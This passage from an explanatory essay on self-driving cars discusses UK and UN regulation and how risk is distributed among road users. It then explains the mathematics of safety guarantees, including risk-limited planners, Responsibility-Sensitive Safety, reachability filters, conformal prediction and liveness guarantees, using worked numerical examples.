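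None of the draft's ten principles requires a vehicle to make progress or keep traffic moving. They do require it, for instance, to behave predictably and to take "timely and contextually appropriate action" when it meets a hazard. An assessor could treat a pointless stop as unpredictable, but would find it harder to object to a car that waits predictably at every junction.

The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement is due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Both Houses must approve the statement before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act.

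The UN rules are further along. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN body adopted the first global regulations for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026. Makers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives parties that approve vehicles under UN regulations six months to object. The regulation takes effect for them at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth object.

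The United States doesn't have to follow. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that it takes part through a separate agreement, under which each country considers whether to put a global regulation into its own law and gives written notice if it can't.

The UN's guidance on how to interpret the regulation will be adopted later, in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). For about two months, makers may therefore have to avoid "unreasonable disruption" of traffic without agreed guidance on what that means.

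Britain has also proposed guidance that would let makers choose how to apply the careful and competent standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour. The choice could affect whether anyone notices hesitation. If the model covers only how quickly a good driver brakes in an emergency, a car that brakes for no reason will easily match it.

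Another proposal, from SAE, is to judge whether a performance problem is an unreasonable risk by both its frequency and its severity (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This would help regulators deal with needless stops that are minor but frequent.

### Who bears the risk

Suppose a city replaces its human drivers with automated cars, and the number of people seriously harmed each year changes as follows. (The figures are invented.)

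| People seriously harmed each year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 70 | 35 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 15 |
| Cyclists | 9 | 14 |
| Patients whose ambulance was late | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 68 |

The total falls by almost a third, so the cars easily meet the German commission's standard. But most of the benefit goes to people in cars. Four times as many patients come to harm, and cyclists suffer over 50% more serious injuries, perhaps because drivers swerve into cycle lanes to get round stopped cars.

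Statistics can't determine whether this is acceptable. One can argue that 32 fewer people come to serious harm, and that rejecting the cars would sacrifice those people to keep the harm evenly distributed. But the cyclists get little from the cars and never agreed to the extra harm. This objection is stronger when the extra harm is avoidable. If the company could prevent it by having its cars stop somewhere else, it can't defend the harm as necessary for the overall reduction.

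Britain's draft addresses part of this. Its sixth principle says that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is weaker than the department's explanation, which says that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The principle allows some increase in risk, and the draft doesn't define "disproportionate". It also protects only road users, which leaves out a patient at home waiting for an ambulance that is stuck behind a stalled car. The eighth principle concerns emergency services, but the draft explains it as detecting and safely following their instructions, which doesn't obviously cover blocking a street before anyone has given an instruction.

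Local authorities have more reason to count such people. The national government can permit driverless passenger services in London only with the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urges the authority to use this power carefully. The committee heard that hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres were causing risk, and that the cars' interactions with emergency services were disjointed. It wants applicants to have clear plans for dealing with those services, and it doubts that safety figures from American cities will hold on London's more complicated streets. A city can refuse consent for a service that would improve national averages but delay its own buses and ambulances. It can also be too strict, since no comparable body represents the passengers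 who would have been safer in a driverless car.

The distribution of risk also depends on whose viewpoint the planner takes. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of an automated car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The automated car may calculate that the manoeuvre is low-risk, while the people in the slower vehicle feel in considerable danger. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from its own perspective and from other road users' perspectives.

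### A planner with a maximum acceptable risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that deals with both the amount of risk and its distribution. They argue that a car has to accept some risk of a collision, because otherwise it will freeze. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user it has detected.
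2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$, can't be in the top level.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that isn't empty.
4. It follows the cheapest trajectory for one time step, then plans again.

The risk to a person from trajectory $u$ is the probability of a collision, $p$, times the expected harm, $H$, at the worst moment:

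$$R(u) = \max_t\; p_t(u)\,H_t(u).$$

Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to estimate harm on a scale from 0 to 1. Their estimate depends on the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle hit. They deliberately left out age and gender.

A planner that counts only the riskiest moment makes the opposite assumption to the cautious one behind equal shares. If the chance of a collision is 1% at each of 50 steps and the harm stays the same, this planner uses a total chance of 1%, while adding up the steps gives 50%. The true chance could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, so two planners with the same $R_{\max}$ can differ fifty-fold in the risk they allow.

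When valid trajectories exist, the cost combines risk, comfort and progress. When none exists, the planner considers only risk. The risk part is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R,$$

where $J_B$ is the average risk to everyone, $J_E$ measures how unequal the risks are, and $J_M$ reflects the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for creating them, and the $w$ terms set how much each principle counts.

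For example, a car can pass close to a cyclist, with a risk of 1 to its passenger and 5 to the cyclist, or it can move towards oncoming traffic, with a risk of 4 to its passenger and 3 to the cyclist. (The units don't matter here, and the other two terms are the same for both options.) A planner that minimises only its passenger's risk passes close. So does one that minimises the average risk, which is 3 for the close pass and 3.5 for moving over. The difference between the two people's risks is 4 for the close pass and 1 for moving over. A planner that adds this difference to the average, with equal weights, gets 3 + 4 = 7 for the close pass and 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 for moving over, so it moves over. This makes the cyclist safer but raises the total risk from 6 to 7.

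Geisslinger and colleagues used 2,000 simulated scenarios to compare their planner with a selfish one and one that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Compared with the selfish planner, theirs exposed pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people to significantly lower risks, and the car's occupants to similar risks. Vulnerable people still bore higher risks than the occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

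The accidents in the simulations support this less clearly, because the advantage for vulnerable people was smaller there. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The simulated traffic also followed fixed movements, so nobody could lose patience with the car and swerve, and the test didn't measure the risk of waiting. Because the traffic couldn't react, the team also left the responsibility principle out of the evaluation.

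The planner may exceed the maximum risk, $R_{\max}$, when every alternative does too, so the car always has a plan, even in a crowd where a strict chance constraint would leave it with none. But this doesn't prevent hesitation. In the team's example, overtaking some cyclists would exceed $R_{\max}$, so the car stays behind them, and that plan remains valid however long it waits. If $R_{\max}$ is low, the car may never overtake, and the risk estimate won't include an impatient driver further back or an ambulance that hasn't come into view.

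### Objections to writing down a number

Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for $R_{\max}$. They want society to agree on one and expect that countries may choose different values. Some of the difficulties would remain even if everyone agreed on a value.

People can't easily relate a limit on the risk of one manoeuvre to the risks they care about. Even if each manoeuvre had only a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone, a car that made ten manoeuvres a mile would cause ten serious injuries per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes of any severity over that distance. *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes the general problem that acceptable risk may be given as deaths per year, severe accidents per year or merely a positive balance, none of which is straightforward to compare with the risk that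 a particular system poses.

A risk limit is also only as reliable as the estimates used to apply it. If one company's software calculates half the risk that another's does for the same manoeuvre, its cars can take twice as much risk under the same limit. A regulator would have to check the predictions against what happens on the road, which requires the collision data that Britain's transport department says it doesn't have.

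Some people will object on principle to a machine that accepts a stated chance of injuring someone. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that society already trades some safety for faster travel when it sets speed limits. This reply is persuasive but incomplete. A planner with a two-second margin also accepts some risk, and leaving the figure unstated makes it harder to challenge. However, a speed limit applies to everyone and is set by a public authority, while a company could set $R_{\max}$ privately and change it overnight.

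Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that their responsibility term, which gives less weight to the safety of people who create risks, could discourage pedestrians from exploiting cars that always stop. This would work only if pedestrians knew about the reduced protection and believed in it. A small child running after a ball doesn't know about it, and neither does someone fleeing an attacker. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software can't reliably tell a careless pedestrian from a desperate one. They cap the reduction below 100%, so the car always gives some weight to the person's safety, but a child who breaks a traffic rule could still get less protection than an adult who obeys it.

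## Safety guarantees that rest on assumptions about others

Because risk limits rest on uncertain estimates, some engineers want a proof as well. A safety guarantee is a proof that a stated harm cannot occur, or is rarer than a stated bound, while stated assumptions hold. In traffic, some of those assumptions have to concern other people, so the guarantee takes the form

$$\text{others' behaviour stays within } A \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the harm does not occur},$$

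where $A$ is the set of behaviours that the designers prepare for.

The choice of $A$ determines whether the car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic can go. With a two-second margin, the car needs a 171-metre gap if its designers allow for drivers who accelerate at up to 3 m/s², so it never uses the 120-metre gaps available. If they allow only for drivers who accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s², it needs 110 metres and goes. Both rules have equally strict proofs, but the second proof doesn't cover a driver who accelerates faster than that.

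Designers can therefore make an agent less conservative by shrinking $A$, without giving up the proof. People will leave the smaller set more often, though, and the guarantee limits the harm only to

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{others leave } A).$$

Nobody can work out the right-hand side by reasoning about the car. It takes measurements of how people behave.

### A safe following distance

The best-known safety guarantee for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aimed to express the legal duty of care mathematically. They argue that driving becomes impossible if a driver must prepare for the extreme worst case, so people prepare for a reasonable worst case. They also reject the rule that a car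 changing lanes must never make anyone else adjust, because a car that followed it would block traffic.

RSS formalises five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the rear car must stay at least this far behind the front car:

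$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}$$

(or zero, if the result is negative). Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$. It then brakes at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\text{lead}}$.

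Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response takes half a second, and the rear car might be accelerating at 2 m/s². With braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the distance is

$$10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 40.4 \text{ metres}.$$

The last column of the table shows how many cars an hour could use the lane if all of them were 5 metres long and kept this distance.

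| Assumed braking | Distance | Time gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own at least 4 m/s², lead at most 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 s | 1,590 |
| Own at least 6 m/s², lead at most 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 s | 2,670 |
| Own at least 4 m/s², lead may stop instantly | 65.4 m | 3.3 s | 1,020 |

Assuming that the lead car may stop instantly means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic can't flow normally on that assumption. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. Better brakes on the rear car also shorten the distance, by 18.4 metres in the table, without requiring more trust in other drivers.

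The proof that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead works by induction. A situation is dangerous when the gap is below $d_{\min}$. After its response time, the rear car must brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. By the definition of $d_{\min}$, this response can't end in a collision, and no collision can happen without a dangerous situation first. A car that starts at a safe gap therefore avoids a collision in each dangerous situation in turn, however long it drives. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reproduced the result for cars travelling one behind another, using proof-checking software.

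The proof considers one pair of cars at a time. A car calculates a limit for each neighbour and follows the strictest one. This works because the basic rules never require a car to slow down for one neighbour and speed up for another. For the same reason, they place few restrictions on the front car. It may brake at any rate up to $b_{\text{lead}}$, even without a reason, and the driver behind is responsible for keeping enough distance. The software that braked needlessly in front of two motorcyclists in 2024 could have satisfied this rule.

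### Avoiding blame and avoiding collisions

RSS aims for a car that never causes a collision and can make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. If everybody followed the rules, there would be no collisions, but RSS doesn't guarantee that a car will never be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway. It can't stop a neighbour from steering into it, and a rule against getting into that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot".

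Other engineers accept the same limit. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a related method that calculates everywhere other road users could go, except through behaviour for which they alone would be to blame. According to the paper, the guarantee extends one or two seconds ahead.

A road user can obey the rules and still be in a collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) reports a simulation in which a pedestrian collided with the front corner of a car, although a check against some of the RSS rules found no improper behaviour towards the car at any step.

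The fifth rule narrows the difference between avoiding blame and avoiding harm. If another driver responds improperly, the car must brake or swerve out of the way, provided that this breaks none of its obligations to others. But the planner calculates the manoeuvre on the assumption that the other driver will keep accelerating, braking or drifting as they are now. If the driver does something else, the manoeuvre may fail, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid a collision.

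A clear division of responsibility is useful for assigning liability but is a poor measure of total harm. A child who runs into the road is injured just as badly when the car is not at fault, and a company that optimises its cars to avoid blame has no reason to prevent crashes that the law would attribute to someone else.

### Values that engineers can't know exactly

Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded an outside check of the formula. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, confirmed it for common situations but found that it can miss a collision partway through braking. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that brakes at no more than 4 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero because the car stops sooner than the lorry. Yet the car closes 1.9 metres on the lorry before its better brakes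 take effect, so it hits the lorry if it starts any closer than that. The original proof had assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so Koopman and colleagues added a term for when it brakes harder.

Their larger objection is that engineers don't know the values to put in. The lead car may have better brakes than expected, or hit a boulder and stop faster than braking alone would allow. The rear car's own brakes may be hot or wet. One car may be on cleared road while the other, slightly to one side, is on ice.

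Breaking an assumption doesn't always lead to a crash. If the lead car in the 40.4-metre example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a follower that accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s² hits it at about 23 km/h. If the follower brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in time. The margin in one assumption can make up for an error in another, but the proof no longer guarantees that the follower will avoid a collision.

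Choosing values that cover every road makes the car useless. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances ranging from 1.4 metres, when the follower has excellent brakes and the car ahead has poor ones, to 727 metres, when the follower is on ice and the car ahead has good grip. They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow regions and proving safety separately for each. On dry, flat road the car would use the short distance that applies there, and on a bridge in near-freezing weather it would switch to the ice region before detecting any ice.

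The proof then holds only if the car has picked the right region, which is a matter of probability. Koopman and colleagues accept this and see an advantage in keeping the uncertain part separate from the proven part. They apply the same approach to people. A car that assumed a child was about to run out from behind every parked vehicle would cause permanent gridlock, but it should slow sharply if a ball rolls into the street.

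### Filters that override the planner

RSS needs a separate definition of safe distance for each kind of encounter. A safety filter is more general. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes it as an automated process that monitors the system and changes the planner's chosen action only when that action would compromise future safety. The planner can be as complicated as its designers like, because the guarantee comes from the filter.

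Engineers calculate when the filter should step in using reachability analysis, which works out the states a system can reach. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) explains why the direction of the calculation matters.

Suppose a person and a robot, both treated as points, are 5 metres apart. The person can move at up to 2 m/s and the robot at up to 1 m/s, and both can turn instantly. The robot plans to move towards the person for two seconds. A forward calculation finds that the person could by then be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 4 metres. The robot's plan ends 3 metres from where the person started, inside the circle, so the planner rejects it. The calculation doesn't account for the robot's ability to change course once it sees where the person goes.

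A backward calculation starts from the collision and finds the states in which the robot can no longer escape. If the person rushes at the robot and the robot retreats, the gap shrinks by 1 metre per second. The person can force a collision within two seconds only if they are less than 2 metres away, so the filter does not override the planner until the gap has shrunk to 2 metres.

| Person's assumed top speed | Gap needed to be safe for 2 s | Gap needed to be safe for 10 s |
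|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 10 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.4 m | 2 m |
| 1 m/s | none | none |

The guarantee holds only for a set length of time, because no gap can protect the robot forever from someone faster who is determined to collide with it.

For real vehicles, engineers compute a value $V(x)$ for every joint state $x$ of the robot and the person. It is zero or negative wherever the person could force a collision within the chosen time. When the state reaches the edge of this region, the filter replaces the planner's action with

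$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R}\,\min_{u_H}\; \nabla V(x)^{\top} f(x, u_H, u_R),$$

where $f$ describes how the state changes. This is the robot's best action against the most harmful thing the person could do at that moment.

The calculation is too slow to repeat for each new scene, so Derajić trains neural networks on solutions computed beforehand. The networks learn only a correction to the measured distance from obstacles, and the correction can only make the robot more careful. Even a poor approximation can't label a spot inside a detected obstacle as safe, but it can still be wrong about whether the robot can stop in time.

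Even a safety filter based on a backward calculation treats the person as an opponent trying to cause a crash. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, found that such filters keep the robot safe but interrupt it too often. A planner may predict, with good reason, that a driver will make room at a roundabout, but the filter still guards against the driver speeding up and steering into the robot. If the filter intervenes every time, the robot gains nothing from a planner that models other people's reactions.

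### Widening predictions after a surprise

One way to relax the worst case is to guard only against what a model of the person considers likely, and to widen the range when the person does something the model didn't predict. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, do this with a single number, $\beta$, for how well the model currently explains the person. In a workshop talk, Bajcsy (2019), in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, gave the formula

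$$P(u_H \mid x_H) \propto e^{\beta\, Q(x_H, u_H)},$$

where $Q$ scores how well an action $u_H$ serves the goal that the model attributes to the person. With a high $\beta$, the person almost always takes the best-scoring action. With $\beta$ near zero, any action is about equally likely.

Suppose the person has three possible actions, with invented scores:

| Action | Score $Q$ | Probability if $\beta = 2$ | Probability if $\beta = 0.1$ |
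|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight on | 0 | 88% | 38% |
| Drift to one side | −1 | 12% | 34% |
| Turn sharply towards the robot | −3 | 0.2% | 28% |

The robot starts out 90% sure that $\beta$ is 2, so it gives a sharp turn only a 3% probability. Then the person turns sharply. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence in the higher value drops to 7%, and the probability of another sharp turn rises to 26%. After the person takes six steps straight ahead, the robot's confidence is back above 90%. The robot is therefore cautious for a few steps after a surprise instead of all the time.

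Fridovich-Keil and colleagues combined these predictions with a planner and controller designed to tolerate errors in the robot's own movement. They describe the resulting paths as, "to a good approximation", collision-free with a probability the user sets. They demonstrated the method with a small quadcopter flying around a pedestrian.

Tian and colleagues built the same idea into a safety filter for cars. Their model treats the driver as either the leader or the follower in a game with the robot. The filter discards any future path that the model gives a probability of 0.001 or less, then guards against the strongest acceleration and steering in the remaining paths. When the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, the model rates all paths about equally likely, and the filter goes back to guarding against the full worst case.

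They simulated 20 interactions for each combination of driver and road. The cars never collided under any filter in the table. The figures are override rates, so lower ones mean fewer interruptions.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case filter | Roundabout, adaptive filter | Highway, worst-case filter | Highway, adaptive filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
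| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The adaptive filter interrupted far less than the worst-case filter when the driver cooperated and about as often when the driver ignored the robot, as intended. Two further tests show that both parts of the method are necessary. A version that relied on the model without checking it collided in 25% of interactions with the driver who ignored the robot. A version that checked its confidence, but used a model in which drivers never react to the robot, had an override rate of 24.7 with a cooperative driver, no better than the worst-case filter.

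Twenty interactions without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%, so the table supports the claim of fewer interruptions much better than the claim of safety. Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The drivers often went where the adaptive filter would have intervened. Even a filter that guarded only against the range of controls each driver later used was more conservative than the drivers were.

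### Keeping a verified way out

A filter that widens its prediction after a surprise may do so too late. If it assumes the person's top speed is 1.2 m/s, it lets the slow robot come within 0.4 metres of them. If the person then rushes at the robot at 2 m/s, the filter can return to the worst case immediately, but the worst case requires a gap of 2 metres. The robot is already too close for escape to be assured.

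Leung and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that a collision-free escape manoeuvre always exist, whatever the other car does. This is stricter than a contingency plan, which prepares only for the responses on its list. At the edge of danger, an ordinary filter ignores the plan and switches to the strongest avoiding action. Usually, though, several actions would preserve an escape. Leung and colleagues' controller picks the one closest to the plan, so that the requirement doesn't restrict the planner too much.

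The controller was tested on a full-size car in a manoeuvre where two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a limited distance, as when one joins a motorway and the other leaves it. It recalculated 100 times a second and avoided a collision even when the other car behaved carelessly or tried to hit the test car. It was safer than following the plan alone, and it drove more smoothly than a switching filter with a similar level of safety.

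The method keeps the worst-case assumption in full while reducing its drawbacks, and it suits encounters between two vehicles. It is less useful for the surrounded car on the motorway, which may have no manoeuvre that is safe against everything its neighbours could do. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how the car itself handles, and Leung and colleagues acknowledge that real cars behave in ways their model leaves out.

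### Bounds from recorded errors

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It sets the limits on other people's behaviour from recorded prediction errors, without any model of why people move as they do. An engineer records $N$ encounters and notes the largest prediction error in each. After sorting these errors from smallest to largest, the engineer takes the one at position

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

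where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of being wrong and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 encounters and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th. If that error is 0.6 metres, the planner keeps the robot clear of a tube with a radius of 0.6 metres around each predicted path. In the next encounter, the person stays inside the tube with a probability of at least 90%.

The bound holds even if the predictor is poor, because poor predictions give a wider tube. But guaranteeing a low failure rate takes a lot of data. The formula gives a finite radius only if $N$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$, which means nine encounters for a 90% guarantee and 999,999 for a failure rate of one in a million. Choosing the failure rate is part of deciding how much risk to accept.

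The method mainly assumes that the new encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that it could have come anywhere in the sequence without changing the probabilities. When people react to the robot, its designers can break this assumption themselves.

### When a new policy changes how people behave

Suppose a company records how pedestrians move around a slow, hesitant car and obtains a tube of 0.6 metres around their predicted paths. This is narrower than the company had feared, so it lets the car drive faster and pass closer. Pedestrians then step back, hurry or change their minds more often, and stray further from the predicted paths. The 0.6-metre tube described only how they behaved under the old policy. If the company measures again and adjusts the policy to fit, their behaviour shifts again.

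This difficulty affects any guarantee based on observed behaviour, including the limits in RSS if regulators set them from today's traffic. Assuming the worst case avoids the difficulty because it covers every reaction, but, as usual, the vehicle makes less progress.

In November 2025, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, proposed a method that updates the policy and the bound together:

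1. Start with a tube so wide that the plan is safe however people react to it.
2. Carry out the plan many times, and use conformal prediction to find the radius $q_j$ that people really needed.
3. Add an allowance for how much people's behaviour could shift when the plan changes. The result is the new radius, $r_{j+1}$.
4. Make a new plan with the new radius, and repeat.

The new radius must satisfy

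$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta_T\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert_\infty,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the old plan, $\pi_{j+1}$ is the new one, and $\beta_T$ limits how far people's paths can shift for each unit of change in the robot's controls. (It is unrelated to the confidence parameter $\beta$.) The requirement is circular, because the new plan depends on the new radius. The researchers get round this by also assuming a limit, $L_U$, on how much the plan changes per metre of radius. With $\kappa = \beta_T L_U$, and $\kappa$ below 1, the smallest radius that is sure to be enough when the tube is shrinking is

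$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa}.$$

For example, suppose the planner has been using a radius of 2 metres, people needed only 0.8, and $\kappa$ is 0.25. The new radius is 1.04 metres, which is the measured 0.8 plus 0.24 to allow for people's reaction to the change in the plan when the radius shrinks by 0.96 metres. If people need 0.9 metres around the bolder plan, 1.04 is still enough, but an engineer who relied on the measurement alone would have chosen 0.8, which is too small.

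Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proved that each new plan is safe with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, provided the sample of recorded runs wasn't unusually misleading. They limited the chance of such a sample to 5% per update. They say an earlier method that also alternated between planning and measuring gave a guarantee only after the process had settled, which might never happen.

The researchers tested the method in simulation on a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per update. The pedestrian moved away from the car, a reaction the researchers deliberately left out of the predictor. The radius shrank and settled at about 0.78 metres, while the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the tube remained at the 90% target. When the researchers recalibrated without the allowance, that share fell to nearly zero in the early rounds before recovering. The share also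 fell to nearly zero when they kept a bound of about 0.54 metres measured at the start, although the car reached its goal with a lower value of the cost function. The guarantee loses its basis when the pedestrian leaves the tube, even if there is no collision.

A second simulation, with a quadcopter flying among five others, is weaker evidence. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 and the quadcopter made better progress, but no method had any collisions. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in training, so their behaviour hardly changed with the policy.

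The assumptions are harder to satisfy on a street than in these tests:

- People's reactions must change gradually with the robot's actions. The simulated pedestrian drifted away smoothly, but a real one at the kerb decides whether to go or wait. A slight change in the car's speed can reverse that decision and move the pedestrian by several metres.
- The plan must change gradually with the radius. The researchers prove this for planning problems with a single best solution and a convex shape, in which the average of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Passing a pedestrian doesn't have that shape, since the average of passing on the left and passing on the right goes through the pedestrian. A slightly wider tube can make the planner switch sides.
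- The limits must be known. The formula for $\beta_T$ adds up effects over every step of the plan, so it can become very large for long plans. The researchers allow estimates from data instead, but then the guarantee is only as good as the estimates.
- People's behaviour must depend on the current policy and not on what they have learned over time. Pedestrians who gradually discover that a car always stops will change their behaviour while the policy stays the same.

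The proof of safety requires $\kappa$ to be below 1, but the proof that the radius converges requires it to be below one third. The quadcopter test used a $\kappa$ of 0.6, which met only the safety condition, though the radius still converged.

A 90% guarantee is far too weak for a car among pedestrians, and a stronger one would need many more runs per update. The result still gives a company that is making its cars more assertive a reason to do so in small steps. The allowance is proportional to the change in the plan, so most of the old evidence stays relevant after a small update, while a large one may require starting again from a wide margin.

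### Noticing that an assumption has failed

A guarantee lapses when its assumptions fail, so the agent needs a way to detect such failures. The simplest way is to compare each assumption with sensor measurements. For example, an RSS car can record whether the car ahead ever brakes harder than $b_{\text{lead}}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives such monitors from the formal model, uses them to measure how well a simulation agrees with the model, and reports the counterexamples to the modelers.

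An earlier warning is more useful. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) tests a scene in which a car with right of way approaches a junction at 21 m/s as a driver on the side road starts to pull out. Because the cars around that driver stay behind the stop line, the prediction model Trajectron++ predicts that the driver will stay too. A filter that monitors the model's accuracy lowers its confidence in the model as soon as the driver moves, and detects the danger 47.8 metres before the line, where stopping in time takes steady braking of 4.6 m/s². A filter that assumes the predictions are correct detects the danger only at 5.83 metres. Stopping in time would then take almost 38 m/s², and the car crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

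A monitor can also be too sensitive. If every odd movement triggers the worst-case filter, the car will often brake needlessly. Choosing the monitor's sensitivity involves the same trade-off between false stops and missed dangers as recognising a closed lane.

Checking an assumption about how often something happens requires counting across many encounters. Suppose people should leave the tube in at most 10% of runs. If an engineer sees them leave in 20 runs out of 100, that is good evidence that the bound has failed, because the chance of this under a valid bound is about 0.2%. Checking a limit of one in a million would take millions of encounters. A fleet can collect that many, but if all its cars assume the worst case when an assumption fails, many may stop at once, as in the San Francisco blackout.

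### Guaranteeing progress

A car that never moves can satisfy every guarantee so far. RSS forbids a stopped car from setting off while the situation is dangerous, but doesn't require the situation ever to become safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their rules to produce an agile driving style, but they proved only the absence of collisions. Filters have the same gap. Two filtered robots can bring each other to a permanent halt, as has happened with robots using control barrier functions.

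Engineers can use reachability analysis to find the states from which a collision is unavoidable, and also those from which a robot is sure to reach its goal in time. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat both safety and this kind of progress, called liveness, in one framework. For any state, it gives the full set of actions that preserve safety, or the full set that preserve liveness, and the filter changes the planner's action only as much as needed to stay within that set. They tested their filters on navigation and rocket-landing problems and on a physical robot.

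Unlike a rocket, which contends only with wind and engine limits, a car must deal with people. To guarantee safety, it is often enough to assume that they won't do certain harmful things. Guaranteeing progress also requires assuming that they will eventually do something helpful, such as leaving a gap or clearing the junction. No such guarantee is possible under a worst-case assumption, because a pedestrian could physically stand in front of the car all day.

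For the left turn, a combined guarantee might be that the car crosses within two minutes without a collision if no oncoming driver accelerates harder than 0.5 m/s² and a gap of at least 110 metres arrives in time for the car to finish turning. Engineers can check both conditions by watching the junction. If such gaps are too rare at rush hour, the engineers know before sending the car there that it needs another route.
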